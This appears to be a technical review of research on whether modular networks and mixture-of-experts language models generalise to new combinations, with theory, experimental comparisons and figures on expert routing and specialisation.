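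A dense linear network, in which all inputs and outputs share a hidden layer, does not have this advantage. Jarvis and colleagues found an exact solution for how such a network learns. It learns separate patterns of correlation in the data, called modes, each at its own speed. The only mode that connects features to turns also involves the tags, because the tags also predict the turns during training. The network therefore can't learn to predict the turns from the features without also learning to predict them partly from the tags. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that no dense network can become systematic on any dataset of this kind.

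But their formulas imply that the failure is a matter of degree. For f features and t copies of the tag, each of strength r, a fully trained network takes a share

2^f / (2^f + t·r²)

of each turn from the features and the rest from the tags. With three features and three copies of strength 1, the shares are 8/11 and 3/11. With ten features they are 99.7 and 0.3 per cent. The network still fails the definition, which requires the tags to have no influence at all, but the practical effect would be small.

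The network becomes systematic only when one module connects features to turns and another connects tags to memorised behaviours. Giving turns and memorised behaviours separate hidden layers is not enough, because the module for turns still receives the tags. If the designer assigns even some of the memorised outputs to the module for turns, that module behaves like the dense network. The designer therefore has to know exactly which inputs and outputs belong together, and the theory does not explain how a network could learn this division.

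Jarvis and colleagues tested the idea on images of three handwritten digits side by side. Each network had to name each digit separately, using 30 outputs, and identify the whole number from 0 to 999, with one output per number. One convolutional network shared its layers between the two tasks, and the other had two parallel halves, one for each task. The split network named the digits with almost no error on both training and test images, while the shared network named them much less accurately on the test images. Neither network generalised when identifying the whole number.

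This is good evidence that a memorising task can interfere with learning a rule when the two share layers, but weaker evidence that learning the rule requires modules. The half of the split network that names digits is an ordinary convolutional network, which receives the whole image and has no built-in division between the three digits. It generalised because it didn't also have to learn the thousand separate numbers.

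### Adding up familiar parts

In Jarvis and colleagues' datasets the tags are explicit inputs, but networks can also create something like a tag. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) studied kernel models, which, like Boopathy and colleagues' simplified network, keep their features fixed and train only the output weights. They assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components the inputs share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as it is to a red square.

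They proved that on a new combination, such a model can only add up values for the components and partial combinations that it saw in training. With two components z₁ and z₂, its output on an unseen pair has to be

f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

For pairs in the training set, the model's output includes a third term, f₁₂(z₁, z₂), which lets it fit any answers. So a kernel model can learn every training example of a task and still be unable to generalise, however much data it has about the separate components.

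A kernel model cannot generalise on the two-digit task from the start of this report if it gives its answer as a number. The correct answers for (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 2) and (1, 3) are 0, 3, 2 and 1. If each answer were a sum of one value per digit, the first and last answers would add up to the same total as the middle two, but the totals are 1 and 5. Lippl and Stachenfeld's own example is equivalence, where a kernel model that has learned that A matches B and B matches C cannot infer that A matches C. It can, however, infer A > C from A > B and B > C, because giving each item a suitable value is enough to order them.

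Even when a sum is the right answer, the model tends to get it partly wrong. Training prefers many small weights to a few large ones, so it gives some of the credit for each training answer to the pair term f₁₂, which contributes nothing on new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. In one family of tasks, the model has to add two numbers and sees only pairs in which at least one number belongs to a chosen set of w values. Its answers on new pairs are then too small by the factor

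wS / (1 + (w − 2)S),

where S measures how strongly the features represent each single component. S is 0.5 if the features contain nothing specific to pairs. For S = 0.4 and w = 1 the factor is 0.67, so the model answers 4 when the correct sum is 6. For w = 3 it is 0.86. Very deep networks with random weights represent almost nothing but complete combinations, which makes them close to lookup tables.

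Lippl and Stachenfeld checked these predictions on convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained in the usual way on pairs of images. On new pairs, the networks' sums were too small, roughly in proportion to the true sum, and larger training sets reduced the error. Moving the two images further apart also reduced it, though only slightly for transformers. They attribute the effect of distance to convolutional filters, which mix images that are close together and so create features specific to the pair. In these experiments, keeping the parts separate in the early layers improved generalisation, even though the designer had not assigned any modules.

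The balance of the training data also mattered. In another task, a context signal determined which of two features the network should classify. In the most skewed training set, the context alone predicted two thirds of the answers. The deep networks evidently relied on the context, since they scored below chance on the combinations left out of training. They scored above chance when the training set left out fewer combinations.

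### Does the division match the task?

The theories make different assumptions about the learner and about who divides the task:

| Theory | Learner | Task | Source of the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boopathy and colleagues | Linear in its weights | Sum of functions of a few projected inputs | Designer sets the form, training finds the projections |
| Jarvis and colleagues | Deep linear network | Features and unique tags | Designer, exactly |
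| Oko and colleagues | Two-layer network that learns features | Sum of polynomials in different directions | Training |
| Lippl and Stachenfeld | Fixed features | Any function of discrete components | Inputs already encode the components |

The two theories that favour modules both assume a modular network whose structure matches the task, and both compare it with a monolithic network that cannot adapt in the relevant way. Boopathy and colleagues' monolithic network has fixed features. Jarvis and colleagues' monolithic network learns features, but it can represent only linear functions and nothing leads it to ignore the tags. The only result in either theory for a modular network whose division is wrong for the task is Jarvis and colleagues' finding that a small error in the assignment removes the benefit.

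Building in the right structure can help even a learner with fixed features. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks do not need exponentially many examples when the answer depends on small patches of the input, which is the kind of structure built into convolution.

Plain networks that learn features can also generalise when answers are not simple sums over a task's components. In experiments by Redhardt and colleagues, fully connected networks handled new combinations of components that combine before a nonlinear step, which means the answers are not in general such sums. They also proved that a network can approximate a family of these tasks with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of components, whereas memorising every combination would take exponentially many. The theorem does not establish that training will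 find such a network or how many examples that would take.

The variety of combinations in the training data, such as pairings of colour and shape, may matter more than the number of examples. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that vision models' accuracy dropped by 27 to 95 per cent on unseen combinations. More examples of the same combinations did not solve the problem, but a greater variety helped. If a network represents each object as the sum of one vector for its colour and one for its shape, seeing each colour and each shape in two combinations can be enough for it to represent the rest. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations but need only 20 vectors, so 20 well-chosen combinations determine the other 80.

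Zhou and colleagues measured how much of the possible reduction in training examples gradient descent achieves. They built target functions by composing functions of two inputs each, and trained dense networks on 512 to 32,768 examples without giving them this structure. These networks needed considerably more data than networks whose connections matched the target's structure. They also let a network learn its own wiring by giving each neuron a position in space and connecting only neurons that are close together. For a tree of functions with eight inputs, this reduced the average error over the range of training-set sizes by 20 per cent, about half the reduction achieved by matched wiring. When the target was a sum of separate modules, learned wiring reduced the error by 56 per cent relative to a dense network.

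When the target was a single function of all eight inputs, with no parts to separate, the result reversed, and the dense network needed fewer examples than the one with learned wiring. When 24 irrelevant inputs were added, the network with learned wiring again needed fewer examples, because it could disconnect them. Some of the benefit of sparse connections therefore comes from ignoring irrelevant inputs rather than from dividing the task.

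## Do modular networks generalise better in experiments?

Networks whose designers matched the modules to the task have mostly handled new combinations better than monolithic networks. When the network has to learn each module's role during training, the advantage is usually small and sometimes absent. How much of any advantage comes from the modules depends on what else differed between the networks.

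### What a fair comparison holds equal

The modular and monolithic networks should have about the same number of weights. Eight modules that are each as large as the monolithic network have eight times its capacity, which could by itself explain a better score. Even with equal numbers of weights, a modular network that runs only one of its eight modules for each input does roughly an eighth of the computation. Researchers should also tune both networks with the same effort and choose settings such as the learning rate without looking at the combinations reserved for the test.

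Giving both networks equal data means training them on the same combinations as well as the same number of examples. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* found that variety in the training data matters more than quantity when vision models have to generalise to new combinations.

Information about the task is the hardest thing to equalise. If the designer of a network for the two-digit task gives each reader its own image, the network no longer has to learn from examples that the digits can be read separately. Training each reader on the parity of its digit gives the network more information. A monolithic network that learns only from final answers gets neither kind of information.

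Experiments also have to test the specific kind of generalisation being claimed, because a network that performs well on noisy or longer inputs may still fail on new combinations of familiar parts.

### Neural module networks

Much of the early evidence comes from visual question answering, in which a network receives an image and a question about it. In 2016 Andreas and colleagues proposed neural module networks for this task. They assembled a new network for each question from a library of trained modules, following a layout that specifies which module feeds which. For "Is there an A left of a B?", one module might find the A, another the B, and a third compare their positions.

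*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset called SQOOP to test such networks on new pairs of objects. Each image contains five letters or digits in random positions, and each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 characters and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. In the hardest version, the training questions pair each first character with only one second character, so the networks train on 36 × 4 = 144 questions and have to answer the other 4,896. Every version has a million training examples, so the harder versions reduce the variety of questions without reducing the amount of data.

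When each character has only one partner, a network can take a shortcut. If questions that begin with A always end with K, the network can learn the pair as a unit, or ignore the K because the A already implies it. Both strategies fail on a question about A and B.

Bahdanau and colleagues tested four general-purpose designs. Two never learned to answer all the questions, however many partners each character had. The others were FiLM, in which the question rescales the image features, and MAC, which works in several steps, each focusing on selected words. Both got fewer than 1 per cent of questions wrong when training covered every question. In the hardest version, FiLM got 34.7 per cent of the new questions wrong and MAC 13.7 per cent; guessing would get half wrong. A module network with a tree layout made almost no errors. One module looks for the first object, another looks for the second,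 and both feed a module that checks the relation.

Unlike FiLM and MAC, the tree relied on the researchers to choose its layout and assign a word to each module. They also connected the same modules in a chain, so that the image passed through the module for the first object, then the one for the second, then the one for the relation. The chain scored barely above chance on new pairs, worse than FiLM and MAC, although it performed well when training included every question. Having three modules with one word each was therefore not enough for the network to generalise to new pairs. A likely reason is that the chain's second module works on the first module's output, and a new pair gives it an output that it did not receive in training. In the tree, both object modules work directly on the image, as they did in training.

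MAC occasionally learned a similar division by itself. In three of 15 runs its error rate was only about 0.5 per cent, and in those runs one step focused on the first object and another on the second.

Bahdanau and colleagues then let training choose between the tree and the chain. The outcome depended heavily on the probability they gave the tree at the start. These are the errors on new pairs in the hardest version, for two types of module:

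| Initial probability of the tree | Separate weights for each word | Shared weights, rescaled for each word |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.9% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Bahdanau and colleagues point out that even the 10 per cent start is high, because a harder task would have far more than two possible layouts.

In another experiment they fixed the tree layout but let each module learn which words to respond to. With one partner per character, these networks had an average error rate of 27.2 per cent, about twice that of MAC. With two partners, nine runs in ten were almost perfect, compared with one in ten for MAC. Slightly more varied data could therefore replace some of the knowledge a designer would otherwise build in, at least when the layout was right.

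### How finely to divide

Even with a correct layout, a designer must choose how much each module covers, such as whether to use one module for all colours or separate modules for red and green. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, 2021) compared these options on questions about handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and brightness. The ten digits, five colours, three sizes and three levels of brightness make 450 combinations. Every network received the correct layout and 210,000 training examples, and the researchers tuned the networks only on familiar combinations.

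Networks with one module for each group of related sub-tasks, such as all the colours, generalised best to new combinations. Networks with a single module for everything did worst, in some cases by about 15 percentage points, and those with a separate module for every sub-task fell in between. On the two tasks where D'Amario and colleagues tried ten times as many examples, accuracy on new combinations did not improve, which suggests that the smallest modules were not held back by having too few examples each. Dividing the image encoder, which processes the pixels first, helped more than dividing the later stages. Earlier module networks had usually shared one encoder among all sub-tasks.

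They then replaced the single trainable encoder of a leading module network with eight, one for each group of sub-tasks. They tested it on CLEVR-CoGenT, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and test. Accuracy rose from 73.2 to 77.3 per cent on the new combinations but fell from 98.0 to 94.4 on familiar ones. It rose from 40 to 52 per cent on questions about an object's shape but fell from 89 to 79 on questions about whether two objects have the same shape. The extra encoders also add weights, so the network's larger size may explain some of the gain.

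### Modules or more data?

Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, separated the effect of modules from that of extra training data. They used gSCAN, a benchmark in which an agent on a grid follows commands such as "push a circle cautiously". Their network had four modules. One located the agent and the target, one planned a path, one decided how to push or pull, and one rewrote the actions to suit the adverb. To act cautiously, for instance, the agent has to look left and right before every movement. Ruis and Lake also generated data for 150 invented adverbs, in addition to the four in the benchmark. These are the percentages of commands for which the whole sequence of actions was correct:

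| Test | Neither | Modules only | Extra adverbs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cautiously", after five examples | 1.1 | 11.4 | 76.3 | 80.0 |
| "Pull while spinning", a new combination | 19.0 | 25.9 | 25.3 | 76.8 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 70 and 40 percentage points over the best earlier methods, but those methods were trained without the extra adverbs. Compared with a monolithic network trained with them, the modular network scored 4 points higher on the first test, which is well within the variation between runs, and 52 points higher on the second. Almost all of the first test's gain from the extra data came from a single invented adverb that closely resembled "cautiously".

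The extra adverbs made the monolithic network worse on four of the five other tests that require new combinations. Ruis and Lake suggest that the new data repeated gaps in the original data, such as the lack of any mention of yellow squares, and so reinforced the network's wrong biases. With modules, they could train only the adverb module on the new data and leave the others unchanged. This is a practical advantage, but the modular network still found yellow squares only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for an earlier method, and every version scored zero when the target lay in a direction that training had not covered.

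The modular network also received more information in training. Ruis and Lake trained each module separately on correct inputs and outputs, such as the true position of the target, while the monolithic network learned only from commands, grids and final actions. The 52 points therefore measure the combined effect of the modules and the training on intermediate answers.

### Two quadrants of a bell curve

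Qian and colleagues had found that a network needs a great deal of data to discover modules by itself. In the second half of their study, Qian and colleagues built the modules in. The network had to learn a bell-shaped hill,

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²)),

within a circle of radius 1. Training covered only the two quadrants in which x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and the test covered the other two. Each input takes all its values during training, but a positive x₁ never occurs with a negative x₂, so the test consists of new combinations of familiar values.

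The modular network passed each of its two inputs through a separate block of neurons that output a single number, and later layers combined the two numbers. One control was a fully connected network with the same number of neurons and layers. The other had a narrow bottleneck, like the modular network, but its first layer mixed the inputs.

The modular network's error was almost the same in all four quadrants, while both controls did much worse in the two left out of training. The bottleneck control shows that keeping the inputs apart was essential and that a narrow interface alone was not enough. Capacity cannot explain the result, because the modular network is the fully connected one with some weights fixed at zero. One can compute the hill by squaring each input, adding the squares and applying an exponential, and each block had learned to square its input, up to a scale and a constant.

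In two or three runs out of 20, however, the modular network learned a wrong solution that fits the training data as well as the right one. In a simple version, each block squares its input but keeps the sign, and the later layers ignore the sign of the total. For the point (0.5, 0.5), the total is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the output is exp(−1) = 0.37, which is correct. For (0.5, −0.5), the total is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 and the output is 1 instead of 0.37. Qian and colleagues left out the five highest and five lowest errors when averaging over the 20 runs, so the averages do not include these failures. The built-in separation rules out many wrong solutions, but not all of those that fit the training data.

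They obtained the same pattern with other functions of the form

f(x₁, x₂) = χ(ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)),

where χ, ψ₁ and ψ₂ were random sine waves, and with training and test regions made of random patches. All these functions have exactly the form that the modular network was built to compute. The experiments therefore measure the value of a correct division and leave open what a wrong one would cost.

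A built-in module may not compute the function intended for it, because later layers may compute it instead. Qian and colleagues tested this on their earlier task of four separate functions, using four blocks followed by three fully connected layers that could have computed the functions on their own. When the blocks were one layer deep, the later layers did part of the computation. When the blocks were at least two layers deep, they computed most of the functions, even with more fully connected layers added. The necessary depth depends on how complicated the functions are.

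### When training has to assign the modules

In all these experiments, the designers decided what each module was for. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 models to find out how well training makes that decision. Their tasks consist of 2 to 32 equally common rules. In the simplest kind of task, each example contains two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that specifies the rule. The correct answer is

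y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂,

where every rule has its own α and β. Mittal and colleagues designed two further kinds of task for recurrent networks and for attention. In the recurrent kind, the rule can change at every step of a sequence. In the attention kind, it determines which other items in the sequence to look up and how to combine them.

They compared four types of model:

| Model | Number of modules | What sets each module's share of the answer |
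|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | One | Not applicable |
| Learned routing | One per rule | The numbers and the rule label |
| Learned routing from the label | One per rule | The rule label alone |
| Perfect routing | One per rule | Fixed in advance, with a separate module for each rule |

In the modular models, every module received the numbers and the label and produced an answer yₘ. The network's output was Σ pₘyₘ, where the shares pₘ added up to 1. All the models had roughly the same number of weights, so with 32 rules each module had about 1/32 of the weights. The models received new random examples at every training step, so they could not overfit.

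Given enough capacity, a monolithic network can compute anything that the other models can, and learned routing can reproduce perfect routing, so the differences in performance mainly reflect which solutions training finds. Models with perfect routing most often performed best and learned fastest, and their lead was largest when there were many rules. Models with learned routing generally outperformed monolithic networks, but often only by a small margin. With few rules, monolithic networks did about as well and sometimes better.

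### Measuring collapse and specialisation

Mittal and colleagues examined the shares to find out what had gone wrong with learned routing. One problem was collapse, in which some modules go unused while others take on several rules. If R is the number of rules and of modules, and p(m) is module m's average share over all examples, their score for the worst case is

collapse = 1 − R · min p(m),

where the minimum is over all modules. It is 0 if the modules contribute equally and 1 if any module is never used. A companion score measures under-use across all the modules instead of only the least used one.

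Equal use doesn't imply that the modules specialise, since every module could contribute equally to every rule. A second score therefore uses the mutual information between module and rule:

lack of specialisation = 1 − I(module; rule) / log R.

It is 0 if knowing which module is active reveals the rule, and 1 if it reveals nothing. With four rules, the two scores distinguish these cases:

| Routing | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
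|---|---|---|
| Each rule has its own module | 0 | 0 |
| One module is idle and another handles two rules | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module contributes a quarter to every rule | 0 | 1 |

In the middle case, the modules' average shares are ¼, ¼, 0 and ½. The active module provides 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the rule, and 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25.

Two other scores measure specialisation in different ways. For alignment, Mittal and colleagues make a table of each module's share for each rule and calculate its distance from the nearest table in which every rule has exactly one module of its own. For adaptation, they change how often the rules occur and check whether the use of the modules changes to match:

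adaptation = average of Σ |p(rᵢ) − q(mᵢ)|,

where p(rᵢ) and q(mᵢ) are the frequencies of the rules and modules, each sorted from lowest to highest. If four rules occur 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the time but each module still contributes 25 per cent, the sum is 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.4. Lower is better on all these scores.

With learned routing, both collapse and specialisation got worse as the number of rules grew, which is when good specialisation would have helped most. Restricting the router's input to the rule label reduced collapse and slightly improved specialisation, but the results remained far from perfect routing, and training still usually failed to give each rule its own module. Irrelevant inputs were therefore only part of the problem.

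All these scores measure how the router distributes rules across modules, and they assume equal numbers of rules and modules. They do not measure what a module computes, and finding that out would require an ablation.

The study is well controlled but narrow. Its rules are synthetic and mostly simple, and every example has a label identifying its rule, which is rare in real-world data. Because the training data were unlimited, the study cannot show whether modules reduce the number of examples needed. Mittal and colleagues did not tune the hyperparameters, so a better learning rate or a penalty on uneven use of the modules might have improved learned routing. Their out-of-distribution tests used larger numbers or sequences of different lengths, and the pattern of results was largely the same as on ordinary test data. They did not test held-out combinations of rules, but they suggest doing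 so in future work.

### Does the designer supply the solution?

An obvious objection to designed modules is that they smuggle in the answer. The comparisons differ in how far this applies:

| Comparison | Weights | What the designer added |
|---|---|---|
| Bahdanau and colleagues, tree and MAC | Different designs | Layout and a word for each module |
| Bahdanau and colleagues, tree and chain | Same modules | The better layout |
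| D'Amario and colleagues, eight encoders and one | More with eight | Groups of related sub-tasks |
| Ruis and Lake, modular and monolithic | Different designs | Sub-tasks and correct intermediate answers |
| Qian and colleagues, modular and fully connected | Fewer in the modular network | Which inputs to keep apart |
| Mittal and colleagues, perfect routing and monolithic | Roughly equal | A module for each rule |
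| Mittal and colleagues, learned routing and monolithic | Roughly equal | Only the number of rules |

The objection is strongest against Ruis and Lake's experiment, because intermediate answers are extra training data. It also applies to the comparison of the tree with MAC. In both cases, a fairer comparison would be with a monolithic network that receives the same information in another form, for example by being trained to output the intermediate answers as well as the final one.

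This objection is weaker against Mittal and colleagues' perfect routing. All four of their models receive the rule label, and perfect routing adds only the instruction to send rule 1 to module 1, rule 2 to module 2, and so on. Any other one-to-one assignment would work equally well, so the instruction contains no information about what the rules compute. It does keep the rules in separate modules, so the models don't have to find such an assignment through training, which they do badly.

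A designer who knows how a task divides has good reason to build that division into the network, just as engineers use convolution because nearby pixels are related. But experiments with such networks support only the claim that correct knowledge of a task helps, and modules are one way to supply it. The evidence that modules help even when nobody knows the division comes from learned routing, where the gains are small. Boopathy and colleagues found that randomly initialised modules did worse than a monolithic network on sums of sine waves, so such modules do not reliably provide even those gains.

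### Modules shared across many tasks

A network might avoid this problem by learning its modules from many related tasks, which is a form of meta-learning. *Modular meta-learning* (2018) first trains a set of modules so that they can be recombined to solve each training task. It then keeps the modules fixed and searches for the combination that best fits a few examples of a new task. The designer specifies how modules may be combined but not what each one does. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) also solves new tasks without changing any weights, by inferring which learned modules to use and in what order.

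In *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) asked when a modular network finds the right modules. They generated tasks with a "teacher" network whose modules they knew, and trained "student" networks on its outputs. The modular students were hypernetworks, which generate the weights of another network. The simplest kind generates a weighted sum of stored sets of weights, and these sets act as the modules. The boundaries between modules are less clear than in a mixture of experts, and Pfeiffer and colleagues describe computation and routing in hypernetworks as inseparable.

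Schug and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, a student can identify the teacher's modules up to a linear transformation without seeing an exponential number of combinations. The student's modules may therefore be mixtures of the teacher's. These mixtures are enough for new combinations, because each of the teacher's modules is a weighted sum of the student's, and so is any weighted sum of the teacher's modules. So generalisation here does not require one module per sub-task, the arrangement that scores well on Mittal and colleagues' specialisation measures.

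The 2023 version reports that, in experiments with limited data, modular students generalised to new combinations but monolithic students did not. The 2024 version adds that this success depends on the conditions identified in the theory. One condition is that no group of modules appears only in isolation from the rest.

Two years later, Redhardt and colleagues, a team that includes Schug, obtained the opposite result for monolithic networks on the same general kind of task. Each of their tasks has the form

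y = Ω ReLU(Σ zₖΘₖx),

where the matrices Θₖ are the components that the task combines, the numbers zₖ say how much each one counts, and Ω is the same for all tasks. Plain networks generalised even when the description of the task was a scrambled code or just a few examples of inputs and outputs. Making the networks larger helped, although it also gave them more room to memorise. The same held for a second family of tasks, in which an agent on a grid has to satisfy a combination of preferences.

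This is the best evidence that built-in modules are unnecessary for systematic generalisation. They could still be useful, because Redhardt and colleagues did not measure whether a modular network of the same size would have needed fewer tasks.

### Tests from 2026

Results from recent experiments are still mixed. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) tests hypernetworks on ARC-1D, a set of puzzles that require a system to infer from a few examples how to transform a row of coloured cells. Training included operations such as "mirror" and "fill" separately, and the test included combinations such as mirroring a row and then filling it. Giving the hypernetwork a label for the task improved its performance on familiar tasks but made it worse at new ones. The main attraction of this approach is recombination, but completely correct solutions emerged less clearly for new combinations of known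 operations than for operations left out of training altogether.

Robot control offers a better-matched comparison. *Communication in modular robotic motor control* (2026) compares a monolithic controller with a modular, two-sided one, each with exactly 69,900 trainable weights. Across a range of noise levels and energy constraints, the two-sided controller succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time on average, substantially more often than the monolithic one. At intermediate noise levels, monolithic controllers succeeded only 38 to 53 per cent of the time. They appeared to recover at high noise, but this recovery was fragile under stronger disturbances. Extra capacity cannot explain the modular controller's lead, but the test measures robustness to noise, not how well the controllers handle new combinations.

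*Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) compares two kinds of network that learn one task after another: a single recurrent network, and a pair of recurrent modules that share an output layer but do not otherwise communicate. The task determines which module receives the input, so the designer supplies the routing here too. Even then, as the title indicates, modules help only under some conditions.

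## Do large language models gain from modules?

Many well-known language models are mixtures of experts, including Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss, according to *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026). The design clearly helps, mostly because it lets a model store more information without doing more computation for each word. Standard training produces experts that are poor modules. They rarely correspond to a subject, and removing the ones that seem irrelevant to a task usually harms the model's performance on it.

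### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward networks, the experts, in place of the single one. For each token it does the following:

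1. The router multiplies the token's activations x by a matrix, which gives each expert a score sᵢ.
2. It turns the scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ).
3. It picks the k experts with the highest probabilities.
4. The layer runs only those experts and adds up their outputs, y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x).

With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the output is 0.64E₁(x) + 0.24E₂(x). The router makes a new choice for every token in every layer, so neighbouring words often go to different experts. Many models also have shared experts, which run for every token.

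Without some correction, routers tend to collapse. An expert that receives more tokens learns faster, which makes the router favour it even more. Wael (2026), in *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, trained a small model with k = 1 and no correction, and within 100 steps most of its layers sent nearly every token to a single expert. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the loss,

n Σ fᵢPᵢ,

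where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts and k = 1, the penalty is 1 if they share the tokens equally and approaches 4 if one expert gets everything.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that balances its experts mainly without such a penalty. In the first few layers, a fixed formula replaces learned routing and assigns each token to experts by the token's identity, regardless of context. The designers evidently did not need those experts to correspond to subjects or skills.

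### Total and active parameters

A model's total parameters are all the weights it stores, and its active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. Wael's main model has 8.5 million parameters outside the experts and four experts of 3.1 million each, counted across all layers, for a total of 21.1 million. With two experts running, 14.8 million are active. Adding four more experts would raise the total to 33.6 million without changing the active number.

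Large models take this much further. These figures for open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 come from *Mixture-of-Experts Serving*, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026):

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active | Routed experts per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
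| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 256 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | 384 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 11% | 128 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 17% | 32 |

The computation per token depends mainly on the number of active parameters, but memory use depends on the total number, because the router may send the next token to any expert.

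### What the gain consists of

Whether experts improve a model depends on what the comparison holds equal. Like Wael, *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) and *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) compare mixtures of experts with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

| Study | Held equal | Mixture of experts compared with dense model |
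|---|---|---|
| Wael | Active parameters and training text | Clearly better |
| Wael | Total parameters and training text | Slightly worse |
| Jelassi and colleagues | Total parameters and training text | About equal on knowledge, worse on reasoning |
| Li and colleagues | Total parameters and training compute | Slightly better, with several times as much text |

Wael's models learned from the same short, simple stories. The loss was 1.654 for a dense model with as many active parameters as the mixture of experts, 1.579 for the mixture of experts, and 1.561 for a dense model with as many total parameters. The mixture of experts therefore achieved 81 per cent of the larger dense model's reduction in loss relative to the smaller one, using 70 per cent as many active parameters as the larger model. Model size explains this ordering without assuming a division of labour among the experts.

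A mixture of experts uses less computation than a dense model of the same total size trained on the same text. Li and colleagues made up the difference by training the mixture on more text. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters, and the best had about 20 per cent of its parameters active. It predicted new text slightly better than a dense model trained with the same amount of computation, and almost as well as one trained with twice as much. But it was trained on 4.6 times as much text as the first dense model.

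To remove that advantage, they trained mixtures of experts repeatedly on the text that the dense models had read once. At the best activation rates, the mixtures still predicted new text better than the dense models did, but the repetition reduced their knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent, a 7-billion-parameter mixture of experts scored 32.9 per cent after training on fresh text and 24.6 per cent after training on repeated text. A dense model with nearly twice the compute scored 31.3 per cent. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) also reports that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data.

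Theories of modular networks predict nearly the opposite, that modularity reduces the number of examples needed. A theoretical paper on mixtures of experts is titled *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026). Its experiments are a weak test of running several experts together, because the trained routers used barely more than one expert per input.

Fitted scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and design, also attribute most of the gain to size. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) obtains

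loss ∝ N^(−0.052) · s^(0.018) · n^(0.005),

where N is the total number of parameters, n the number of experts, and s the number of experts divided by the number that run. Doubling N lowers the loss by about 3.5 per cent. Doubling n while keeping N and s fixed, which cuts the same model into finer pieces, raises it by about 0.3 per cent. If the division itself were the source of the gain, finer division ought to help. There is probably a best range, because Li and colleagues found that running one large expert and running very many small ones were both usually worse than something in between.

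More experts are still worth having if memory is not a constraint. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares five training budgets. At each one, models with a smaller share of active parameters could reach a lower loss, and the best design had more total parameters and fewer active ones.

Jelassi and colleagues offer an explanation of why experts might help more with knowledge than with reasoning. Suppose a model has to memorise arbitrary labels for a million inputs, each represented by 100 numbers. A dense model needs on the order of a million parameters, all of them active. If a router instead divides the inputs among 100 experts, each expert memorises about 10,000 labels, and only about 10,000 parameters have to be active at once (ignoring constants and logarithms).

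Some problems cannot be divided among experts. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs a certain width to tell whether two points in a graph are connected through a third, and that adding more experts cannot make up for insufficient width. Consistent with this theory, the mixtures of experts they trained did worse on mathematics and common sense than dense models of the same total size. But every model was trained on the same 65 billion tokens, so the mixtures of experts also received less compute. Li and colleagues made up for this by training their best 7-billion-parameter mixture of experts on additional fresh text. It scored 15.5 per cent on school mathematics problems, compared with 13.3 per cent for a dense model given nearly twice as much compute. Mixtures of experts therefore do not seem to be inherently weak at reasoning, at least when they have many layers.

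### What experts specialise in

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, examined whether experts specialise in subjects such as medicine or mathematics, using a standard mixture of experts with 128 experts per layer. They took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters according to the router's probabilities. The clusters corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, so the tokens of any one document were scattered over many clusters.

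Experts may also specialise in the output they produce rather than the input they process. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that experts in the late layers of OLMoE, an open model, mostly do narrow jobs, such as closing a bracket in the typesetting language LaTeX, which can come up in a text on any subject.

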